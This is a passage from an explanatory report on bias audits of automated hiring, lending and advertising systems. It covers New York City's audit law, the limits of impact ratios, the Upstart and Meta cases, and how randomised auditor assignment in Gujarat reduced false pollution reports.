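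selected ÷ (known applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (known applicants + x)

In the earlier retailer example, 160 of 200 applicants stated their sex, and the software passed 48 of 80 men and 41 of 80 women, for a ratio of 0.85. If the other 40 were all women and none had passed, the women's rate would be 41 ÷ 120, or 34%, and the ratio would be 0.57. But the retailer knows that 13 of the 40 passed, so if all 40 were women, the women's rate would be 54 ÷ 120, or 45%, and the ratio would be 0.75.

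Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. They recommend that auditors also publish results for people who didn't state their group, which the law does not require.

DCWP's guidance forbids auditors from inferring missing data on sex and race. BABL AI nevertheless passed HackerRank in an audit that relied on inferences from names, a year after the city published that guidance.

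Despite these weaknesses, some companies made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and displayed every result in green.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

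The department mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received only two during the audit period. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Even with a working hotline, applicants may never learn that a tool was used if the employer doesn't notify them.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool every day for a year could cost up to about $546,000. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper.

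DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. However, Levine's early priorities also include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, so the department will have to divide its attention between these and hiring audits.

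The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend the bias-audit duty. A bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. Federal changes could also force a revision of Local Law 144, which takes its sex and race categories from the workforce report that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting.

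An amendment to New York State's human rights law may put more pressure on employers to act. It sets out a disparate-impact test much like the federal one, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer that published an impact ratio of 0.70 and did nothing about it could comply with New York City's audit law and still lose a discrimination case.

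### Small groups and the choice of comparison

Better enforcement would not fix the ratio's instability in small groups. One of DCWP's own examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Splitting them by race and sex gives 14 groups, two of which have only four people. In a group of four, one person changes the rate by 25 percentage points. Asian women have the lowest ratio, 0.33, because 3 of 12 (25%) scored above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups. One of those groups is Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, with 3 of 4.

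If a perfectly fair tool gave each of these 168 people an even chance of scoring above the median, at least one of the 14 groups would still have a ratio below 0.8 more than 99% of the time. An employer that treated every such ratio as discrimination would be investigating differences that arose by chance.

The rule allows auditors to leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish its size and selection rate and justify the omission. Auditors most often leave out the ratios for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans. Omitting these ratios avoids unreliable results but gives the smallest groups the least protection. In the culture-fit example, four people make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor would have to include their ratio.

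Significance tests help to separate real gaps from chance, but they need large samples. If a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.8, an auditor would need nearly 400 people of each sex for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With very large samples, even tiny differences can be significant. If a tool passes 50.2% of a million men and 50.0% of a million women, the difference is significant (z = 2.8), but the ratio is 0.996 and few people would consider the difference important.

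The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two employers:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very selective employer | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 |
| Less selective employer | 90% | 73% | 17 points | 0.81 |

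Only the very selective employer falls below the four-fifths threshold, although the disparity affects a much smaller share of its Black applicants. The less selective employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. An auditor who compared rejection rates could therefore conclude that the less selective employer deserves more scrutiny.

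Some tools have no obvious group of applicants to count. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a jobs website and recommends ten people to a recruiter. The auditor could compare those ten with everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications, and might get a different ratio each time. Local Law 144 does not cover such searches, because the people they find haven't applied for the job. Other tools write a description of each candidate and leave the decision to a recruiter, so the software makes no selections to count.

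### Definitions of fairness that conflict

In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a member of the public objected that New York's draft rules equated bias with differences between groups. The commenter argued that an audit must also consider whether the scores are valid. For example, in the retailer's past data, about 60% of male trainees and 40% of female trainees received a good rating from their manager. Suppose these rates also hold for 100 men and 100 women who apply this year.

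Software that predicted the ratings perfectly would still pass 60 men and 40 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.67.

Real software makes mistakes, so the retailer might ask it to make them equally often for men and women. Say it passes 80% of the applicants who would get a good rating and 20% of those who wouldn't:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would get a good rating, and pass | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
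| Would not get a good rating, but pass | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Total who pass | 56 | 44 |
| Share of those who pass who would get a good rating | 86% | 73% |

The error rates are equal, but the impact ratio is 0.79, and a pass is a better sign of success for a man than for a woman. The retailer can't remove these differences without giving up something else. Let p be the share of a group that would get a good rating, t the share of those people the software passes, and f the share of everyone else it passes. The group's selection rate is:

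pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

If men and women have the same t and f but a different p, their selection rates can be equal only if t = f. The software would then pass unsuitable applicants as often as suitable ones, which makes it useless. The share of passing applicants who would get a good rating is:

pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

If p differs between men and women, this can be the same for both only if f = 0, meaning that the software never passes an unsuitable applicant. In 2017, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a general version of this conflict holds for risk scores.

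The retailer's choice of definition should depend on whether the managers' ratings were accurate. If the managers underrated women, the 40% figure is too low, and error rates based on it would make biased software look correct. Selection rates do not use the ratings, so they would still show the gap. If the ratings were accurate, equal selection rates would require the retailer to reject more men who would do well or pass more women who wouldn't. New York's law requires selection rates or their equivalent for scores, and leaves this question to the discrimination laws.

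### When the threshold becomes the goal

The four-fifths threshold began as a guide to help federal officials decide which employers to investigate. Raghavan and Kim point out that courts have accepted claims against employers with ratios above 0.8 and rejected claims against employers with ratios below it, particularly where the numbers were small.

Software developers now use the threshold as a target when building models. A vendor builds a model, compares its selection rates across groups, removes features that contribute to a gap, and repeats this until the model passes. Some researchers automate the process with an algorithm that searches for the most accurate model with a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim worry mainly that developers will build models to pass the test without learning why the gap arose. They also suspect that some firms do this mainly to avoid lawsuits.

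A model can meet the threshold and still serve one group badly. Suppose the retailer's software chose 50 of the 100 men skilfully and 50 of the 100 women at random, so that 45 of the chosen men but only 20 of the chosen women would get a good rating. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but half the women who deserved a place would miss out by chance. If many of the chosen women then struggled, managers might wrongly conclude that women make poor trainees.

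A company can also make a disparity look smaller than it is. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed worried that the law's room for interpretation would help companies acting in bad faith.

Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison of selection rates but add other tests before launch. They want developers to report how accurate a model is, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether the same score predicts the same performance for men and women. A developer can run these tests on past employees, whose performance is known. After launch, the employer can study real applicants but never learns how the rejected ones would have performed. Neither stage provides everything an auditor needs. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from later claims.

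They also think selection rates put useful pressure on companies. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but have very different gaps in selection rates between groups. A company that has to explain its gap has a reason to look for a model with a smaller gap.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Process audit | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Did the organisation look for bias and act on what it found? | Do decisions or errors differ between groups? |
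| Data needed | Dated records, interviews and, ideally, old versions of the model | Decisions and each person's group. Error rates also require knowing who would have succeeded |
| When usable | From the first design decision | Before launch on test data. On real decisions, only once enough people have applied |
| Cost | Often weeks of work for the auditor and staff | Low if the data exist, but collecting data on groups can be expensive or impossible |
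| Typical false comfort | "We followed every step, so the software is fair" | "Our ratio is above 0.8, so the software is fair" |
| What a bad result tells you to do | Carry out the missing step and find out what it would have caught | Look for the cause, and consider suspending the software in the meantime |

South Wales Police had a poor process in 2020 but no proven disparity. After losing in court, the force improved its process by commissioning independent tests, which showed only a small disparity at the recommended setting. The earlier software may have been just as fair, but the force had no way of knowing.

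pymetrics is an example of a good process with a large disparity at some positions. Customer B, in the earlier example of a supplier with two customers, combines a poor process with a large disparity, if it relied on the supplier's pooled audit and never tested its own version.

These cases call for different responses. The police force needed to start testing, but had no known gap to repair. pymetrics needed to find out why careful tests had missed the gaps. Customer B should stop using its version until it finds the cause, and ask why nobody had looked.

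The best argument for outcome tests is that they measure the decisions that affect applicants, whatever the company's files contain. A woman whom the software wrongly rejects gains nothing from a record that the company met to discuss fairness. Comparing selection rates also doesn't require anyone to judge who deserved the job, so a company can't use biased performance ratings to explain away a gap before anyone sees it.

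Defenders of process audits reply that a ratio can be calculated only after many people have applied, and that it doesn't identify the cause of a disparity. By the time 400 women have applied, the software may have unfairly rejected dozens of them. The employer still can't tell from the ratio whether to change the training data, the cut-off or the advertising. New York's experience also shows that a published ratio may largely describe other employers' applicants. A law could fix this by requiring separate results for each employer and job, but the samples would be smaller.

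Process audits can begin before anyone has applied, and they work even at a company that hires five people a year. They can also reveal which step somebody skipped and who was responsible. Critics reply that a company can document every step and still treat people unfairly, as pymetrics did at some positions. A defender could answer that a good process would include counting real decisions for each job and acting on the results. But that count is an outcome test, and it is the part of the process most likely to have caught the gaps at pymetrics.

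Much of this disagreement depends on the data an organisation has. A large employer with thousands of applicants who state their race and sex has little excuse for not counting its decisions by group. At a firm with 20 applicants a year, the ratio between groups' selection rates is mostly noise, and records of how the firm chose and checked its software are better evidence of whether it took bias seriously.

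## How have process and outcome checks been combined?

Some organisations have run process and outcome checks on the same system. Upstart, a US lending platform, let a law firm test its credit model and recommend changes to its bias-testing procedures. Meta agreed to meet numerical targets for how it delivers housing advertisements and to have an outside reviewer verify its figures. Singapore's government built AI Verify, a toolkit that combines a checklist about procedures with technical tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method for outsiders to grade the process and results of an AI project, and tried it on two systems.

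| | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer could see | What followed a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart | Upstart and two advocacy groups, by agreement | The model and its data | A recommendation that Upstart could refuse |
| Meta | Meta proposed one and the Justice Department consented | Totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement | An explanation and repair plan, then possibly a judge |
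| AI Verify | Nobody, because companies usually test themselves | Whatever the company enters | Nothing automatic |
| Carnegie Mellon | The researchers did the reviews themselves | Interviews with staff and users | Recommendations |

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart's lending model considers applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending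 Model* (2024).

The monitor ran its own tests, so this was a direct assessment. It first looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that help the model solely or largely because they correlate with a characteristic such as race. It found no good evidence of any, although some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. The monitor examined inputs one at a time, so it could have missed a proxy that the model creates by combining several.

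The monitor then compared outcomes and found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. It also found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but these were below its thresholds. The Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) announced that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", but that wording leaves out the smaller differences.

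A gap in approval rates doesn't by itself break US lending law. But the law can require a lender to switch to a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender about as well with less disparity. The retailer's version without employment dates was a possible alternative. It had a better impact ratio but rejected several good trainees. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for less disparity, and Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much.

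The monitor looked for alternative models by varying the training settings and using optimisation software to search for combinations of inputs that reduced the disparity. It would not recommend a model that performed meaningfully worse, failed ordinary validation checks, created a significant new disparity for another group, or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups than for others.

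The search produced a model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished the analysis. Relman Colfax therefore never checked whether the alternative was less accurate for some groups, and recommended that Upstart run this kind of search on its later models. Any outside reviewer could have this problem with a company that updates its software often.

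### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about what "performs as well" means. Because every accuracy figure is uncertain, the monitor calculated an "Uncertainty Interval", the range in which the current model's accuracy was likely to fall. It presumed that any alternative model within this range would serve Upstart's business as well as the current one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the current model's prediction error is 5.0%, with a likely range of 4.8% to 5.2%. The monitor would accept an alternative with an error of 5.1% because it falls inside that range. Upstart instead measures the difference between the two models' errors and the uncertainty in that difference. If both models are tested on the same loans, the hard-to-predict loans raise both error rates, so their effect largely cancels out in the difference. The difference might then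 be 0.1 percentage points, with a range of 0.06 to 0.14, and Upstart would reject the alternative as less accurate.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is more accurate than another, but a detectable difference can be too small to matter to a business. Some of the monitor's tests suggested that the difference between Upstart's model and the alternative was that small. The alternative predicted default essentially as well, although Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, and the monitor's estimates of the wider business effects were mixed. Upstart replied that the company relies on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

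The monitor's rule may also have a weakness. If the range mainly reflects the size of the test sample, a larger sample would shrink it, and the lender would have to give up less accuracy even though each loss of accuracy would cost its business the same as before. Some lenders set a fixed tolerance instead. For example, a lender that doesn't rebuild a model until its performance has dropped by more than 5% could accept the same drop in exchange for less disparity. This seems the fairest of the three standards, because the lender already tolerates that loss of accuracy.

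Upstart rejected the standard, and the monitor, Relman Colfax, could not impose it. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. The current model is tuned to the chosen measure, so alternatives usually score slightly lower. Elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". A process auditor could confirm that the lender searched for fairer models before every update, even if the lender rejected every one it found.

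Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved the disparity tests it runs before each model update, and it now searches for alternatives when a group's approval ratio is below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths threshold. Before the monitoring began, it had also stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. Upstart says its own standard can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The final report contains no figures on whether Black applicants' approval rates improved.

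### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the company's algorithms for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the two sides filed a settlement the same day. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to build a "variance reduction system".

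The system compares an advertisement's eligible audience with the people who saw it. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days, with each user weighted by how many advertisements they saw. If women make up 50% of this weighted audience but receive 42% of the showings of a flat-rental advertisement, the variance is 8 percentage points. Meta does the same for race, which it estimates from users' surnames and areas with a version of the method that US lenders use.

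In January 2023 the two sides agreed what share of housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10%, and what share within 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the reviewer's fifth report, gives these results for advertisements with at least 300 showings between May and August 2024:

| | Variance allowed | Target share of advertisements | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
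| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met a separate set of targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 showings.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, recalculated these shares and got the same figures as Meta. But it started from totals that Meta had compiled for each advertisement, so it might not have noticed errors in them. It had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial dataset to check Meta's methods for sampling users, estimating race and calculating variance. It found that the sampling was unbiased but the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Some real samples were also too small, and some showings were missing from the calculations. Guidehouse concluded that these problems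 could not have changed the result, because Meta had beaten every target by at least 3.4 percentage points.

The settlement also required Meta to take steps such as training the staff who work on advertising algorithms, removing some targeting options, and reporting how often it failed to recognise a housing advertisement. But Guidehouse's job was to verify the numerical targets, not the training.

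If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond. After two misses in a row, either side could start a formal dispute, which could end with a judge imposing a remedy. A judge could also settle disputes over what information Guidehouse needed. Upstart's monitor had no judge to settle disputes or impose remedies.

### What the targets missed

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta called the first successful verification "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system". Independent researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) later tested what the system did for the people it was meant to benefit, in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 matched pairs of advertisements and declared only one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. The advertisements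 were for things like hair products, golf and college courses, because Meta can reject housing advertisements that aren't declared as such. Each ran for a day on a $20 budget, to audiences the researchers had balanced by race and sex.

The system reduced variance. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. This finding is less certain than it looks because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline. They estimated it from the average of the ads that ran with the system on. Their other main findings don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, the average ad reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more.

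In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Narrowing a gap by giving the better-served group less, without giving the other group more, is called levelling down. The settlement didn't forbid it. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting each budget equally across four separate advertisements, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money, so the loss of reach came from Meta's design, and fairness didn't require it.

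Another gap in the targets is that they count how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement for a flat that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Its variance is zero, although only one woman has heard about the flat. The baseline also depends on how many advertisements Meta showed each user in the past, and Ebadolahi thinks a fairness target should not depend on that.

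Large and small advertisements also count equally. From data on about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if a company left out the largest 19%, the fairness rules would not cover about 79% of all impressions. They present this as a loophole but do not claim that Meta used it. They suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but without the court-backed targets. When the researchers declared the hair-product advertisement as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with the system off. This test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

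The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Five more full reporting periods fell within the agreement's term, but the page was last updated in January 2025 and has no results for them. It also does not show whether the agreement lasted its full term or ended early, which either side could have asked the court to order.

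### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022 and made open source in 2023, combines process and outcome checks. The company first completes a checklist based on 11 principles, including fairness, data governance and human oversight. For each item, it states whether it took the step and describes the documents that prove it. The software then tests the model, but only for fairness, explainability and robustness.

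For the fairness test, the company supplies the data, says which groups to compare and chooses a measure, such as selection rates or error rates. The checklist answers and test results go into one report. If the retailer used the toolkit, a reader could see the retailer's stated reason for choosing the impact ratio next to the ratio itself. But the retailer would have chosen the data, groups and measure, and AI Verify sets no pass mark. The toolkit's developers say it can't guarantee that a system is free of bias.

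In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 outside firms that specialise in testing. The participants often had to create their own test data because ready-made data rarely suited a particular application. They found it useful to test the intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and learned that AI models used as graders need careful human checking. The pilot showed that outside firms can test working applications, but it did not measure whether the testing made those applications fairer to different groups.

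### Carnegie Mellon's framework

The framework by Kim and colleagues has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a project, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring it after launch. An interview guide has questions for leaders, designers, developers, the staff who put the system into use, its users and the people it affects. The reviewer uses a maturity matrix to grade each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, a team could get a good process grade for studying how staff work before introducing an AI tool, but a poor outcome grade because the tool doesn't fit that work. The fourth part is a template for the final report, which includes recommendations and an overall grade. One possible grade is that the reviewer did not have enough access to judge.

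The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool to show that the business was using AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for".

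Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some interviewees struggled to answer questions about earlier stages. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend holding the first review early, when mistakes are easier to fix and staff still remember their decisions.

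These findings are useful, but nearly all are about process. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation in either trial, so they never tested the part of the framework that grades outcomes against such evidence. They also did not measure differences between demographic groups. An auditor with only these interviews would probably have to give the grade for insufficient access.

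The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance after a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Some thought reviewers would judge the same evidence differently, and one said that mistakes could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. Another found the framework too general. The praise is weak evidence that the framework works, partly because the researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and part of their funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

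Kim and colleagues say they do not establish that a better process causes better outcomes. They treat this as a widely accepted premise, and they grade both process and outcomes because each alone gives an incomplete picture of a system. To test the framework's effectiveness properly, they would want a randomised study that tracks whether organisations' systems improve over time.

### What the stronger designs share

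Meta's settlement and Upstart's monitorship produced the most informative evidence, partly because both used numbers that the company could fail to meet. Meta's targets were set before each reporting period, so it could not choose an easier one after seeing its results. Upstart and its monitor agreed on a threshold for disparity but not on how much accuracy to give up, and the most important recommendation failed for that reason. A lender and its auditor should agree on both numbers before looking for alternatives.

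A fixed target also has to measure what people need. Meta could meet every target while fewer people saw the advertisements. A better agreement would have required Meta to count the people who saw them and ensure that the number did not fall for any group.

A reviewer's own tests can reveal things the company did not look for. Upstart's monitor found a probable alternative by building models itself. Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic and methods but could not run experiments on the live system, and outside researchers discovered the fall in reach. The advertising budget for their main experiment was only about $1,440 (72 advertisements at $20 each), although designing and analysing it took far more work.

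The third advantage is repeated measurement. Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months, and Upstart tests its model before each update. A similar arrangement at pymetrics would have given an outside reviewer the results for each job several times a year and required the company to explain any result below the threshold.

Combining process and outcome checks takes a lot of time and money. The Upstart monitorship lasted more than three years, and Relman Colfax reported that the safeguards for confidential data made testing much slower and more laborious than it would be inside a company or for a regulator. Meta had to pay its reviewer throughout, while advertisers and users bore much of the burden of the system itself. The Carnegie Mellon trials took between 11 and 22 hours of interviews for two systems, not counting analysis, and the researchers would ideally repeat the review after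 every stage of a project.

Few companies are likely to volunteer for third-party assurance. One expert told Kim and colleagues that they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Upstart agreed to its monitor after pressure from advocacy groups and senators, and Meta accepted a reviewer to settle a federal lawsuit.

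## What keeps a paid auditor independent?

Suppose the retailer wants an audit of its file on version 1.4. It chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee, decides which documents to hand over, and can hire a different auditor next year. Even a scrupulous auditor knows that failing the retailer could lose this client, and that a reputation for failing companies could lose others. The applicants, who would suffer most from a careless pass, have no say in how the audit is arranged.

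The retailer can benefit from this arrangement without bribing anyone. Suppose its file is borderline and each honest auditor has a 30% chance of passing it. If the retailer sounds out five auditors, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one will be inclined to pass it, and the retailer can hire that one. Accountants call this opinion shopping. It works best where the criteria leave a lot to judgement, as they do in bias audits.

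*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other fields, much of which shows the same pressure. Car owners who can choose where to have their exhaust emissions tested pick lenient testers and tend not to return to a station that failed them. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. None of these studies is about AI, but the customer's power over the auditor is similar.

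A weak audit can also do harm by reassuring people. Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the German Marshall Fund, argues that audits will not make companies accountable while the word "audit" is ambiguous and the standards are inadequate. HCLTech's summary of the paper, *AI audit washing*, says that at worst a poor audit can deflect attention from a harm or even excuse it.

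The hiring vendor HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the audit's scope and publicity, and people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the results. A job applicant who heard only that HireVue had passed an outside audit would not have known about these limits.

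### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

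The safeguards did not work. Before the study began, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

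| Change | What the researchers did | How it affected the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Drew each plant's auditor by lot | The plant could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one |
| Central payment | Paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund | The fee covered the work and did not depend on the result |
| Back-checks | Sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks | An auditor who invented a reading might be caught |
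| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | Paid 52,500 rupees to the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the rest | Telling the truth earned more money |

To measure accuracy, they compared each auditor's reading with the back-check of the same pollutant:

difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They then averaged the differences across pollutants, weighting air and water equally. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average.

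Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. About 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

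Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives, rather than better auditors, caused the drop in false reports.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

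The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit. Honest audits might have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them. New York employers, by contrast, face no penalty under the city's audit law for a poor impact ratio.

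Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its introduction. They also followed the plants for only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

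### What AI regulators could copy

Random assignment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one for each company that needs an audit. But an auditor may need weeks to understand an unfamiliar system, and would have to start again with the next client. For complex work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year.

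Central payment is also feasible. Companies could pay a levy into a fund that pays auditors a fixed rate for each type of system. The rate has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will skip some of it. A generous fee without other reforms is also risky, because an auditor could keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the client, and write the same report.

Back-checks are harder to copy in bias audits. Two engineers can measure the smoke from one chimney a few days apart and expect similar numbers, but only some parts of a bias audit can be repeated this way. A second auditor can rerun the March script on the archived résumés, or recalculate selection rates from the employer's original decisions, and any large difference from the first auditor's figures needs an explanation.

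Other parts depend on judgement. If the first auditor decides that the head of recruitment did her job despite missing two monthly reviews, a second could disagree without either being dishonest. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent in a randomised trial. But two auditors can also agree and both be wrong. If the retailer's analysts had deleted 19 failed tests, both auditors would be relying on the same incomplete file.

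One way around this is to give auditors a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could ask a cooperative company to submit a file with planted faults, such as a test of the wrong software version or a sign-off dated after the launch. The auditor would not know which client's file had been altered. This would measure how carefully auditors look, but not whether they can find faults that nobody thought to plant.

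Back-checks don't have to be frequent to deter auditors who cheat often. If a regulator rechecks each audit with a 20% probability and always recognises a false one, the chance of catching an auditor who files k false reports is:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

An auditor who wrote 10 false reports would have an 89% chance of being caught, but one who wrote 3 would have a 49% chance. Many AI auditors may have few clients, so a regulator would need to recheck a larger share of their work or impose heavier penalties.

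Auditors should earn accuracy pay only for work that somebody can check by measuring again, such as recalculating ratios and finding planted faults. A bonus for agreeing with a second auditor's judgement would encourage them to guess the conventional answer instead of giving their own.

### Who checks the checkers?

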